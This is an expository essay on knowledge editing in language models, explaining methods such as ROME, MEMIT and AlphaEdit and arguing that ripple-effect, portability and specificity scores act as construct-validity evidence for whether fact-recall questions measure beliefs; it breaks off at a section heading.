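# What fact-recall questions measure: ripple-effect, portability and specificity tests in knowledge editing as validity evidence

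## Recall questions, edits, and the two kinds of validity

Knowledge editing is the practice of changing one fact in a language model while leaving the rest of the model as it was. A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training on a very large body of text makes it good at completing factual sentences, but some completions are wrong, and others go out of date, such as when a country elects a new president. Retraining the model for every such case is too expensive, so researchers developed editing methods as a cheaper way to correct it.

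Edits also work as experiments. Suppose a researcher edits a model to answer that Watts Humphrey attended the University of Michigan instead of Trinity College, an example from *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023). If the old answer came from something like a belief, the model should now also answer that Humphrey studied in Ann Arbor rather than Dublin, and its answers about other people should not change. If only the edited answer changes, the question was measuring something much narrower than a belief.

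Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). A recall item is a prompt that gives the subject and relation and leaves the model to fill in the object. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" are both recall items for this triple. An edit replaces the object with a new one, o\*, such as baseball. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) write this as (s, r, o → o\*) in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*.

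*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), the source of the Jordan example, points out that this format leaves out spatial and temporal reasoning, mathematics and know-how. The format does not even cover symmetry, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" count as two separate associations.

### Three ways to change a fact

The simplest way to edit a fact, called in-context editing, is to state the new fact in the prompt before the question. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) do not change, and the edit lasts only as long as the sentence stays in the prompt. Some versions add worked examples of other edited facts, or fetch the relevant fact from a stored list for each new question.

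Ordinary fine-tuning continues the model's training on the new sentence. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to lower −log P(o\* | x), where x is the recall item, until the model gives o\* a high probability. Nothing in that objective protects other facts, and it shows. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They got the new answer every time, but the model then also preferred the new answer on nearly 90% of questions about similar subjects, for whom it was false. Capping how far each weight could move cured this and brought the opposite trouble: the new answer now held up under rewording only 48% of the time. (A later variant, synthetic document finetuning, trains on many generated documents that treat the new fact as true.)

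Locate-then-edit methods try to make more targeted changes, and they rely on a particular view of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part multiplies its input by a first matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed viewing the feed-forward part as a memory, in which each key in the first matrix responds to some pattern in the text and the matching value in the second holds the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

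Meng and colleagues used a coarser version of the same idea. Let k be the whole vector that enters the second matrix, W. The layer's output is then v = Wk, and W behaves like a lookup table. It maps a key that encodes "Space Needle" to a value that encodes properties of the Space Needle, including its location in Seattle.

To find out which layers matter, they ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 factual prompts and added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. This lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Then they restored single internal states from the run without noise. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points, and further tests traced most of the effect at that position to the feed-forward parts of the middle layers.

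ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, is the method they built on this. It edits W in one middle layer, in three steps.

1. Find the key. ROME runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random prefixes and averages the vectors that reach W at the name's last token. The average is k\*.
2. Find the value. Gradient descent searches for a vector v\* that would make the model complete the recall item with o\* if the layer were to output it at that token. A penalty term keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to what they were. The weights have not changed yet.
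3. Rewrite W so that k\* retrieves v\*, at the smallest possible squared error on everything else that W stores.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Here W is the old matrix and Ŵ the new one. The numerator of Λ, v\* − Wk\*, is the gap between the value the layer should return for this subject and the value it returns now. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of ordinary text, so C records the directions in which keys usually point. In practice, C is estimated from a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the change away from directions that many other keys share. The superscript T turns a column into a row, and a column times a row is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator of Λ and gives exactly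 v\*.

It is worth asking what the same update does to some other key k. A line of algebra gives a shift of ρ(v\* − Wk\*), where

$$\rho = \frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

A prompt whose key has ρ = 0.1 receives a tenth of the change. A reworded question still contains the subject's name, so its key should be close to k\* and it should receive most of the change. A question about a similar subject may have a somewhat similar key, in which case some of the new answer leaks into it. But a question that reverses the fact starts from a different name with its own key, and the formula has no term that carries the new fact there. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits run in one direction and that changing the reverse statement takes a second edit. A transformer also processes text from left to right, so the key at the end of "Pierre Curie" is the same whether the sentence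 goes on to his profession or his birthplace, and the later layers have to determine which of the two the new value applies to.

MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands of facts together by fitting all the new key-value pairs by least squares and spreading the change over several layers (six in GPT-J). ROME forces its one new pair to hold exactly, and *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats this as the major difference between the two methods' objectives. AlphaEdit, introduced in *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), multiplies the update by a projection matrix that removes any part that would act on the keys of a large sample of existing facts, so the layer's output for those keys stays the same. This protection weakens as edits accumulate. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found that performance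 was stable up to 3,000 successive edits and worse after about 5,000.

A successful edit of this kind does not show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reported surprising differences between where causal tracing locates a fact and where editing works. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the edited layer as where these methods write, not necessarily where the fact is stored. An edit gives a researcher control over an answer, and the other scores provide evidence about whether it also gives control over anything behind that answer.

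### Four scores and two datasets

Editing papers judge edits by some or all of four scores, each a mean over many edits. In the formulas below, P′ is the probability the edited model assigns, x is the recall item used for the edit, and 1[…] is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

*Efficacy* is how often the edited model gives the new answer to x. Two formulas are in use, one strict and one lenient:

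$$\text{strict:}\;\; \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_y P'(y\mid x)=o^*\big] \qquad\quad \text{lenient:}\;\; \mathbb{1}\big[P'(o^*\mid x)>P'(o\mid x)\big]$$

The strict formula requires the new object to be the most probable answer, while the lenient one requires only that it be more probable than the old object. A model that gives the new object, baseball, 3% and the old one, basketball, 2% passes the lenient test even if it would write "golf". In the MEMIT experiments, GPT-J scored 15% on the lenient test before any edit, because it already ranked some false objects above the true ones.

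*Paraphrase generalization* uses the same two formulas with a rewording of the recall item in place of x. 

*Portability*, which Yao and colleagues introduced, applies the strict formula to questions whose answers follow from the edited fact:

$$\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_y P'(y\mid x_p)=y_p\big]$$

Here x_p is such a question and y_p is the answer that would be right if the edit were true. Their questions either refer to the subject by an alias, reverse the relation, or need one further step of reasoning, as with Humphrey and Ann Arbor. For the last type, they kept only questions where the model could already supply the second fact (in this example, that the University of Michigan is in Ann Arbor).

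*Specificity* has the least settled definition. Three versions are common:

- the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model gives the same answer as the original model, 1[f′(z) = f(z)], where z is an unrelated question and f and f′ are the answers before and after the edit;
- the share of questions about neighboring subjects on which the true object still beats the new one, 1[P′(o | sₙ, r) > P′(o\* | sₙ, r)], where sₙ is another subject for which the old object o is correct;
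- plain accuracy on an unrelated fact after the edit.

Comparing specificity scores across versions of the metric is not very informative. An untouched model scores 100% on the same-answer version by definition, but in the MEMIT experiments, untouched GPT-J scored 83.5% on the neighboring-subject version and 27.0% on the plain-accuracy version. A score of 27% after an edit would therefore indicate severe damage on the first two versions but match the untouched model on the third.

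The terminology is also confusing. Many papers, including the one by Yao and colleagues, call specificity "locality" and efficacy "reliability". In testing theory, reliability means the consistency of a measurement. A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same weight twice in a row, even if that weight is wrong. In an editing paper, 99% reliability means that the model gave the edited answer to 99% of the edited questions, which doesn't measure consistency.

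Most published values of these scores come from two datasets. One is CounterFact, which was released with ROME and contains 21,919 records. Each record pairs a true fact with a false replacement that the unedited model scores low relative to the truth. It also includes two paraphrases, ten prompts about neighboring subjects, and three prompts for generating longer text. Studies that use CounterFact usually apply the lenient formula and the neighboring-subject version of specificity.

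The other dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), which turned relations into natural-language questions to train systems that extract facts from text. Editing researchers later reused the questions. The ROME and MEMIT studies used a subset of 10,000 records, each with a fact, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact. The zsRE edits insert correct information, whereas CounterFact's insert falsehoods, and zsRE's scoring is strict.

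The choice of dataset can determine whether a test detects damage. In the ROME experiments on GPT-2 XL, every editing method scored between 23.2% and 24.9% for specificity on zsRE, against 24.2% for the unedited model, so none appeared to do any damage. On CounterFact, plain fine-tuning of the same model lowered specificity from 78.1% to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues explain that zsRE draws its unrelated questions from a huge space of possible facts, while edits mostly affect closely neighboring ones. Even with AlphaEdit, which uses a projection to limit such damage, 2,000 edits lowered the CounterFact specificity of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) from 89.5% to 67.9% in tests by Fang and colleagues.

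These scores do replicate. Suresh and Hariharan reran AlphaEdit on that model and came within about a point of the original efficacy, paraphrase and specificity figures on CounterFact. They could not reproduce another CounterFact score, "consistency", which compares longer generated text with reference texts. They got 3.4, compared with 32.4 in the original paper, and could not resolve the discrepancy from the released code.

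### Construct validity

Engineers devised all four scores to find out which edits work, but the scores can also serve as evidence about the recall item. The theory for that second use comes from psychological testing and is about seventy years old. Some researchers already apply it to language models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that the field often reports a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself. For example, a model that scores well on a set of mathematics problems is said to have mathematical reasoning. People make the same confusion on a smaller scale when they treat a correct completion as a belief.

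Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, considered tests meant to measure something that no single observation defines. They called this a construct, a postulated attribute that test performance should reflect. In their example, scores on a "test X" correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at that news.

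X correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fraternity brothers and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and patients with an anxiety diagnosis have the highest average score of four diagnostic groups. X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aim or value-orientation, which makes it hard to argue that it measures ambition.

The argument depends on the whole pattern of correlations, including those that did not appear. Cronbach and Meehl called such a pattern, together with the theory that predicts it, a nomological network. Trochim, in *The Nomological Network*, translates the term as "lawful network", after its Greek root. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so "anxiety" is whatever has those relations to sweating, tenseness and the rest. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, says that psychologists cite the idea far more than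 they use it. He complains that few of them have followed the advice to quantify validity in this way, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske divided validity evidence into two kinds in 1959. *Convergent validity* is agreement between different measures of the same attribute, as when a questionnaire, a friend's rating and a measure of palm sweat all identify the same people as anxious. *Discriminant validity* is the lack of agreement between measures of attributes that should be unrelated. If scores on an anxiety test track vocabulary size, the test is partly measuring vocabulary. Two questionnaires may also agree merely because they share a format, since some people tick "yes" to everything. This effect is known as method variance, and Campbell and Fiske proposed a table of correlations, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, to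 expose it. Much the same problem arises with recall items, because a paraphrase of a recall item is another short question that contains the same name.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) presents a rival view that drops the network. On this view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. A thermometer is valid because temperature is real and makes the mercury rise. Correlations may help show that a test is valid, but they are not part of what validity is. On this realist account, a recall item could fail in two ways. The model may contain nothing that counts as a belief about Humphrey's university, or it may contain such a belief but something else may produce the model's answer.

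Editing suits the realist account unusually well because an edit is an intervention, whereas testers of people mostly have to rely on correlations. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by the same three authors, argues that a causal reading of differences between people does not carry over to processes inside any one person unless the measurement model represents those processes explicitly. Editing experiments fit this warning because they measure changes within a single language model, which is the level at which a claim about belief has to hold.

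The weak point is that nobody can change "the belief" directly. An editor changes weights or a prompt, and chooses the change by its effect on the recall item. ROME selects the value vector v\* because it makes the model produce the new object o\* on that item, so high efficacy is the least one should expect. Similarly, a therapist could improve a patient's score on an anxiety questionnaire by coaching them to tick calmer boxes, and detecting this would require checking another sign of anxiety, such as sweaty palms. Efficacy is therefore a check that the manipulation took hold, and is neither convergent nor discriminant evidence.

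The remaining scores do bear on validity, though a bad result usually has more than one possible explanation. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out in 1955 that when two tests of one construct fail to correlate as predicted, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct. In knowledge editing, it may also lie in the edit itself.

| Score | What should happen if the recall item measures a belief and the edit changed it | Kind of evidence |
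|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The recall item gets the new answer | Neither; a check on the manipulation |
| Paraphrase generalization | Rewordings get the new answer too | Convergent, but weak, because the method of testing hardly differs |
| Portability | Questions that depend on the fact get answers that fit the new one | Convergent, and stronger, because the questions ask for something else |
| Specificity | Questions that do not depend on the fact keep their answers | Discriminant |

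## Theory: what should change, and what should not, if the question measures a belief

One of CounterFact's edits, which Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, cite as an example, moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Suppose an editing method makes this change, and the model now completes "The Louvre is in the city of" with "Rome". A researcher who wants to know whether the completion reflects a belief can ask the edited model which country the Louvre is in. The reasoning behind this test has four premises:

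1. What a belief does partly defines it. A belief about where the Louvre is should affect answers and decisions that depend on where the Louvre is.
2. The recall item measures the model's belief about where the Louvre is.
3. The edit changed that belief.
4. The model has the other facts it needs, such as that Rome is in Italy, and can combine them with the new one.

If all four premises hold, the edited model should place the Louvre in Italy and answer questions unrelated to the Louvre's location as it did before. If the model still answers "France", at least one premise is false. The researcher is testing the second premise, but any of the four could be the false one, so the researcher needs separate evidence for the other three. An answer of "Italy" supports the second premise but does not prove it, since the editing method might have changed the country directly.

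### Why a belief should have consequences

The first premise has a long history in philosophy. Daniel Dennett's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) summarizes it, treats beliefs as patterns in behavior. If a woman boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions, an observer can make sense of her behavior by supposing she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, to have the belief is to fit such a pattern. A single completion is too little behavior to form a pattern. Saying that a model believes the Louvre is in Rome is only worthwhile if it predicts more than the model's completing one sentence with "Rome".

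Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, are more specific about the pattern. People who reflect on premises they believe typically come to believe what plainly follows. If they believe an action would bring about a result they want, they typically form an intention to act, and in the right conditions they assert what they believe. A recall question tests only the assertion. Because people often miss obvious conclusions, a model that occasionally names the wrong country after an edit is still compatible with belief on this account, but a success rate near zero is much harder to reconcile with it.

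Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, comes closest to describing the test that editing researchers now run. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help lead to any other, given suitable further beliefs. Subdoxastic states, by contrast, store information and help produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. Suppose that a speaker's language system stores a grammatical rule r, and that the speaker comes to believe that if r is true, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who believes r will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. An ordinary speaker won't, even though their language system uses r whenever they judge a sentence. A language model could likewise store "Louvre, Rome" in a form that it can use to complete sentences but not for anything else.

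Stich's second mark of belief is that people can normally become conscious of what they believe and report it. A recall item tests something like the ability to report. One of Stich's examples separates the two marks. In an experiment, men rated a photograph of a woman as more attractive when her pupils had been enlarged, but they didn't notice the difference. Some might have noticed it if asked. Stich still denies that they already believed the pupils were larger, because that information was cut off from their other reasoning.

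Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, adapt these ideas to language models. They propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, each a matter of degree:

- accuracy, on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs;
- coherence, across rewordings and logically related sentences;
- uniformity, so that the same way of reading off beliefs works in different subject areas;
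- use, meaning that the representation helps to determine the model's output in the way a belief should.

They suggest testing whether a model uses an internal state by intervening on it. A researcher might push the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood, then check whether the model's advice for a rainy day gets worse. Editing the Louvre's location is the same kind of experiment, except that the editor usually picks the state to change by its effect on one sentence.

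Herrmann and Levinstein also hesitate to demand consistency between a model's beliefs before and after its weights change. This reservation affects specificity more than portability, because specificity tests compare answers from before and after an edit and so assume some stability over time. Portability tests can reveal incoherence at a single moment, as when an edited model puts the Louvre in both Rome and France.

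Whether any language model has the required pattern is an empirical question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single hidden number could stand for a model's degree of belief. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with unknown results. Each case came with 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For a yes-or-no decision j, they modeled the probability of "yes" as

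$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where z, between 0 and 1, is the inferred degree of belief, the logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), and α and β are fitted separately for each prompt. They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse.

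This is good evidence that it can be useful to describe strong models as having beliefs. However, it comes from judgments about material in the prompt, whereas the Louvre's location is a fact stored in the weights. Weaker models also did worse, so the result supports the first premise less well for the small models used in many editing experiments.

### Beliefs in fragments

Some philosophers deny that beliefs have to hang together this well. A person may know that a friend has moved to Rome and still count on her spare room when planning a weekend in Paris. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, lists David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker, Andy Egan and Donald Davidson among those who would divide a person's beliefs into compartments, or fragments. On the usual picture, one map of the world guides everything a person does. On the fragmented picture there are several maps, and correcting one leaves the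 others out of date. (Davidson appears on both sides of this dispute, since Herrmann and Levinstein cite him for the view that isolated "beliefs" would not be beliefs at all.)

If beliefs can be fragmented, an edited model might believe that the Louvre is in Rome when it completes sentences about museums and that it is in France when it answers questions about countries. This possibility weakens the test, because one failed consequence no longer shows that the recall item failed to measure a belief. The test is still useful, because if a fragment guides only one completion, calling it a belief explains nothing. Norby objects more generally that, in the contexts where philosophers usually invoke fragments, the term does not refer to anything in people's psychology. Anyone who claims that language models have fragmented beliefs should therefore be able to predict which answers will change together.

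Schwitzgebel takes a middle position in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. He discusses people who sincerely assert that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act otherwise. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it. A model that says the Louvre is in Italy after an edit, but still recommends a flight to Paris to see it, might be a similar case.

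How a mind stores its beliefs affects how much else should change automatically when one belief changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares maps with sentences. Moving a mountain on a map also changes its distance from the coast and the direction of the hike to it. Changing the sentence "the peak is 15 km north of the river" changes no other sentence until someone works out the consequences. If a model stores the Louvre's location in something like a map, the country should change along with the city. If it stores separate sentences, "The Louvre is in France" could survive the edit until some step of reasoning replaces it. In that case, a wrong answer to the country question would be a failure to update, which also happens to people with ordinary beliefs.

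### What follows from moving the Louvre

Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effect of an edit δ as the set R(δ) of facts that the model must add, change or delete "to reflect the world state after the edit". They call the number of facts in this set the severity of the edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests six kinds of change and non-change near the edited fact. For the Louvre, some answers are clear and others are not:

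| Question to the edited model | Answer before | Answer that fits the edit | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is the Louvre in? | France | Italy | Rome is in Italy |
| In which year did the Louvre open as a museum? | 1793 | 1793 | A new location does not change the date |
| Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Paris | Paris | The edit concerns a different building |
| Where does the Mona Lisa hang? | The Louvre, in Paris | The Louvre, in Rome, or some other museum in Paris | Nothing in the edit |
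| Did the Louvre move, or was it always in Rome? | Neither | Either | Nothing in the edit |

Even the clear cases rest on judgment. After an edit that places the Louvre in Rome, someone could keep the belief "The Louvre is in France" by deciding that Rome is in France. That would also require changing beliefs about the Colosseum, the city's language and much else. Cohen and colleagues use a change to Rome's country as their example of a severe edit. Logic permits either answer, but "Italy" is right because it requires far less revision elsewhere.

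The Louvre's opening year should stay the same if the museum moved to Rome last year. This is less certain if the museum was always in Rome, because the Louvre opened during the French Revolution in a former royal palace in Paris. Even then, a new date would be hard to justify, since nothing in the edit suggests one.

The Mona Lisa is a harder case. Before the edit, the model accepts that the Louvre is in Paris, that the Mona Lisa hangs in the Louvre, and that the Mona Lisa is in Paris. After an edit that places the Louvre in Rome, the model must give up one of the other two beliefs to stay consistent, and either will do. A benchmark that accepts only "Rome" or only "Paris" as the painting's location would therefore mark a defensible answer as an error.

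### The missing standard of belief revision

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that such cases are common and that the field has no clear account of what a correct edit should do. They treat editing as belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should take in new information. Philosophers have debated this problem for decades without agreement. Three of the paper's twelve open problems apply directly to the Louvre example.

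An edit can leave many possible worlds open. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both citizens of some other country. David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but people often disagree about which world that is.

This problem is worse because an editing method typically receives only a pair such as "The Louvre is in" and "Rome", with no source, evidence or conversation. A person told that the Louvre is in Rome would ask what had happened, or whether the speaker meant a new branch.

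The right conclusion also depends on what else the model believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about ravens. If every raven seen so far is black and only one object in the world remains unobserved, finding that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain, the apple is almost no evidence. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation. Similarly, after an edit that places the Louvre in Rome, a model that treats the Mona Lisa as part of the Louvre's collection should conclude that the painting is in Rome too, while one that treats it as a fixture of Paris should not. To grade the answer fairly, we would need to know how the model treated the painting before the edit.

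#### Logical standards

The classical theory of belief revision is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It consists of rules, called postulates, for revising a set of beliefs, and several correspond closely to the scores that editing researchers use. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) gives the postulates in plain language. One requires the agent to believe the new statement after the revision, which corresponds to efficacy. Another requires two ways of stating the same belief to produce the same result, which corresponds to paraphrase generalization. A third allows the agent to hold only the old beliefs, the new one and whatever follows from them, which covers part of specificity. Portability corresponds to the theory's assumption that belief sets are logically closed, meaning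 that they already contain everything that follows from them (*From Doyle to AGM*, 2026). No real system can store such a set, so later researchers developed belief bases as a more practical alternative.

AGM also separates revision from contraction, which *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes as removing a belief without asserting its negation. The Louvre edit requires both, because the model has to accept that the Louvre is in Rome, give up the belief that it is in Paris, and also give up some belief about the Mona Lisa. Under AGM, as Hase and colleagues report it, a model should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value. No accepted theory measures that value, so this rule does not determine where the model should now place the painting.

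Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, try to define the gap precisely. They use "deduction anchor", A, for the old beliefs that an editor holds fixed. The edit, E, should reach everything that follows from A and E together. They call this set the editing boundary and write it as B(A ∪ E). The editor must remove any old beliefs that contradict something inside the boundary.

With an empty anchor, almost nothing follows from the Louvre edit except rewordings of it. We can't even conclude that the Louvre is in Italy, because that requires the belief that Rome is in Italy. If the anchor instead contains every belief that the edit doesn't directly contradict, it includes both "The Mona Lisa hangs in the Louvre" and "The Mona Lisa is in Paris". Together with the edit, these beliefs produce a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Liu and colleagues argue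 that earlier editing work implicitly assumed one of these two anchors.

They also tested for the conflict by adding to the prompt a false statement that one city was near a city in another country, then asking which country the first city was in. The models became less certain of their answers, and the drop appeared to be larger in models that reasoned better. So an edited model that is less certain about a related question may have detected a real conflict.

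#### The Bayesian standard

Hase and colleagues prefer a Bayesian standard, which replaces all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief. If P₀ gives an agent's probabilities before it learns E, its new probabilities should be

$$P_1(\cdot)=P_0(\cdot\mid E)$$

After an edit that places the Louvre in Rome, the model's probability that the Mona Lisa is in Rome should equal the probability it gave that claim before the edit, conditional on the Louvre being in Rome. If that probability was 0.7, the test should check for a probability near 0.7 and not give full marks to either "Rome" or "Paris". This standard is exact but hard to apply, because nobody has a list of an ordinary language model's conditional probabilities. The model can also express uncertainty in two ways, by giving "Rome" a probability of 70% or by writing "Rome, I am 70% sure", and an edit may change one without the other.

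To avoid these problems, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could compute the right answer. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and added dependencies such as a link between where people studied and their occupations. They trained a small transformer with 83 million parameters on the corpus and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. For an occupation that depends on education, the Bayesian model computes

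$$p(\text{job}\mid \text{person})=\sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job}\mid\text{school})\;p(\text{school}\mid\text{person})$$

In one test, researchers edited a language model to change Grace Stone Coates's school to San Salvador University. By the Bayesian calculation, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new school but kept the old occupation.

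This was typical. In the cases where a dependent answer should have changed, the edited model gave the new answer to the edited item 100% of the time and the right dependent answer 1% of the time. Its accuracy on other people hardly changed. This is a very clear case of recall changing alone, but it does not show that recall items in general measure isolated associations, because this model was incoherent before it was edited. The probabilities it gave to a statement and its negation failed to add up to one by about as much before the edits as after. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

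### Replies to the critique

One reply is to give the model the missing context. Liu and colleagues replace each bare fact with a description of an event that would bring it about. For the Louvre, this might be a treaty under which France sends the museum and its collection to Rome, which gives the Mona Lisa question an answer. For each event, they had GPT-3.5 write five questions with answers, including one deliberately undecidable question whose correct answer is "I don't know". A Llama 2 chat model answered related questions with more certainty when its prompt contained the event rather than the bare fact. This doesn't show that its answers were more accurate, and the standard for what follows from an event is itself a set of answers written by another language model.

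Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, offer stronger evidence that context matters. They measured how often a model states a new fact and then contradicts it, for example by saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then explaining that it is in Paris. As a comparison, they forced an unedited Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to begin its answer with the new fact. It went on to contradict the fact 95.6% of the time. The rate fell to 6.6% when they added a story explaining the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to move the tower.

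Li and colleagues go too far in taking the 95.6% as proof that inserting isolated facts is inherently flawed, because forcing the first words of an answer changes nothing inside the model. A model that believes the tower is in Paris should correct the sentence. The experiment shows that a model can produce the new answer while everything behind that answer stays the same, and that giving the model a reason for the change makes it far more likely to accept it.

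Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) go further in *Believe It or Not* by writing a several-paragraph description of a world in which the new fact is true, which they call a universe context. This is part of their work on belief depth, meaning how far an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. In their example, gravity follows an inverse cube law. You can't tell from that claim alone whether a year on Earth changes length, but the description can specify this.

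The remedy creates a problem for validity testing, because any consequence stated in the story becomes one more fact to recall. If the treaty text mentions that tourists now see the Mona Lisa in Rome, asking where the painting hangs no longer tests inference. A good story would include enough detail to determine the answer without stating it.

Another reply is to keep the bare edit and choose more carefully which questions to score. Hase and colleagues' critique barely applies to the country question, since any sensible revision puts the Louvre in Italy. Questions the edit leaves undetermined can still be used in pairs to test consistency. Either "the Mona Lisa is in the Louvre" or "the Mona Lisa is in Paris" is an acceptable answer from an edited model, as long as it does not give both. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point about the number of stars in the Milky Way. Nobody knows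 whether it is odd or even, but a coherent believer has to accept that it is one or the other.

### Reading the outcomes

If we set aside the undetermined questions, each edit has eight possible outcomes. In the table, recall and consequences "move" if the model gives the answer that fits the edit, and neighbors "move" if the model changes its answers about facts that should have stayed the same.

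| Recall | Consequences | Neighbors | What the outcome suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Move | Stay | The expected result if the item measures a belief and the edit changed it |
| Moves | Stay | Stay | Recall has moved alone, which has at least five explanations |
| Moves | Move | Move | The edit was too broad; "Italy" may come from a general pull toward Rome, with no inference involved |
| Moves | Stay | Move | The edit tied "Rome" to a type of prompt, such as any question about the city of a Parisian landmark |
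| Stays | Move | Stay | The belief may have changed without the item detecting it, which counts against the item |
| Stays | Move | Move | A broad change missed the item; hard to interpret |
| Stays | Stay | Move | The edit damaged the model without inserting the fact |
| Stays | Stay | Stay | The edit failed and the item remains untested |

Averaging over many edits can hide these patterns. A portability score of 50% might mean that half the edits carried over to all their consequences, or that every edit carried over to half of them. The first would suggest that recall items measure beliefs for some facts but not others, while the second looks more like fragmented or in-between belief.

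Much of the dispute concerns the second row, where recall moves alone. Hase and colleagues name three possible sources of such failures: the editing method, the model's ability to keep its beliefs consistent, and the possibility that the model reproduces the views of the many people who wrote its training text and has no single view of its own. The test itself can also be at fault. For the Louvre, the main rival explanations are these:

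1. *The item taps an isolated association.* The model completes "The Louvre is in the city of" from a stored link between the words, and nothing else in its behavior depends on that link. Only this explanation counts directly against the recall item. It predicts that consequences will stay put under every method of editing, even in a model that reasons well.
2. *The edit reached only the item's own pathway.* The original answer, "Paris", may have come from a state that also supported "France", while the edit produced "Rome" by a separate route. Hase and colleagues give a reason to expect this: a few steps of training that make one answer more likely look much like ordinary next-token prediction, which never taught the model to revise its beliefs. A different method that changed both answers would support this explanation.
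3. *The model cannot draw the inference for any fact.* It may know that the Colosseum is in Rome and that Rome is in Italy, and still fail to combine the two. The same kind of question about unedited facts would reveal this.
4. *The expected answer is wrong.* The benchmark may insist that the Mona Lisa is now in Rome, or that it is still in Paris. Some facts also have several correct objects. Hase and colleagues note that CounterFact expects "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession, though a Google search lists thirteen.
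5. *The scoring misleads.* A strict comparison of strings could reject "the Italian Republic" where it expects "Italy". The error can also be on the recall side, since the lenient formula for efficacy can count an edit as successful when the model would not write "Rome".

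## Tests of consequences within one language

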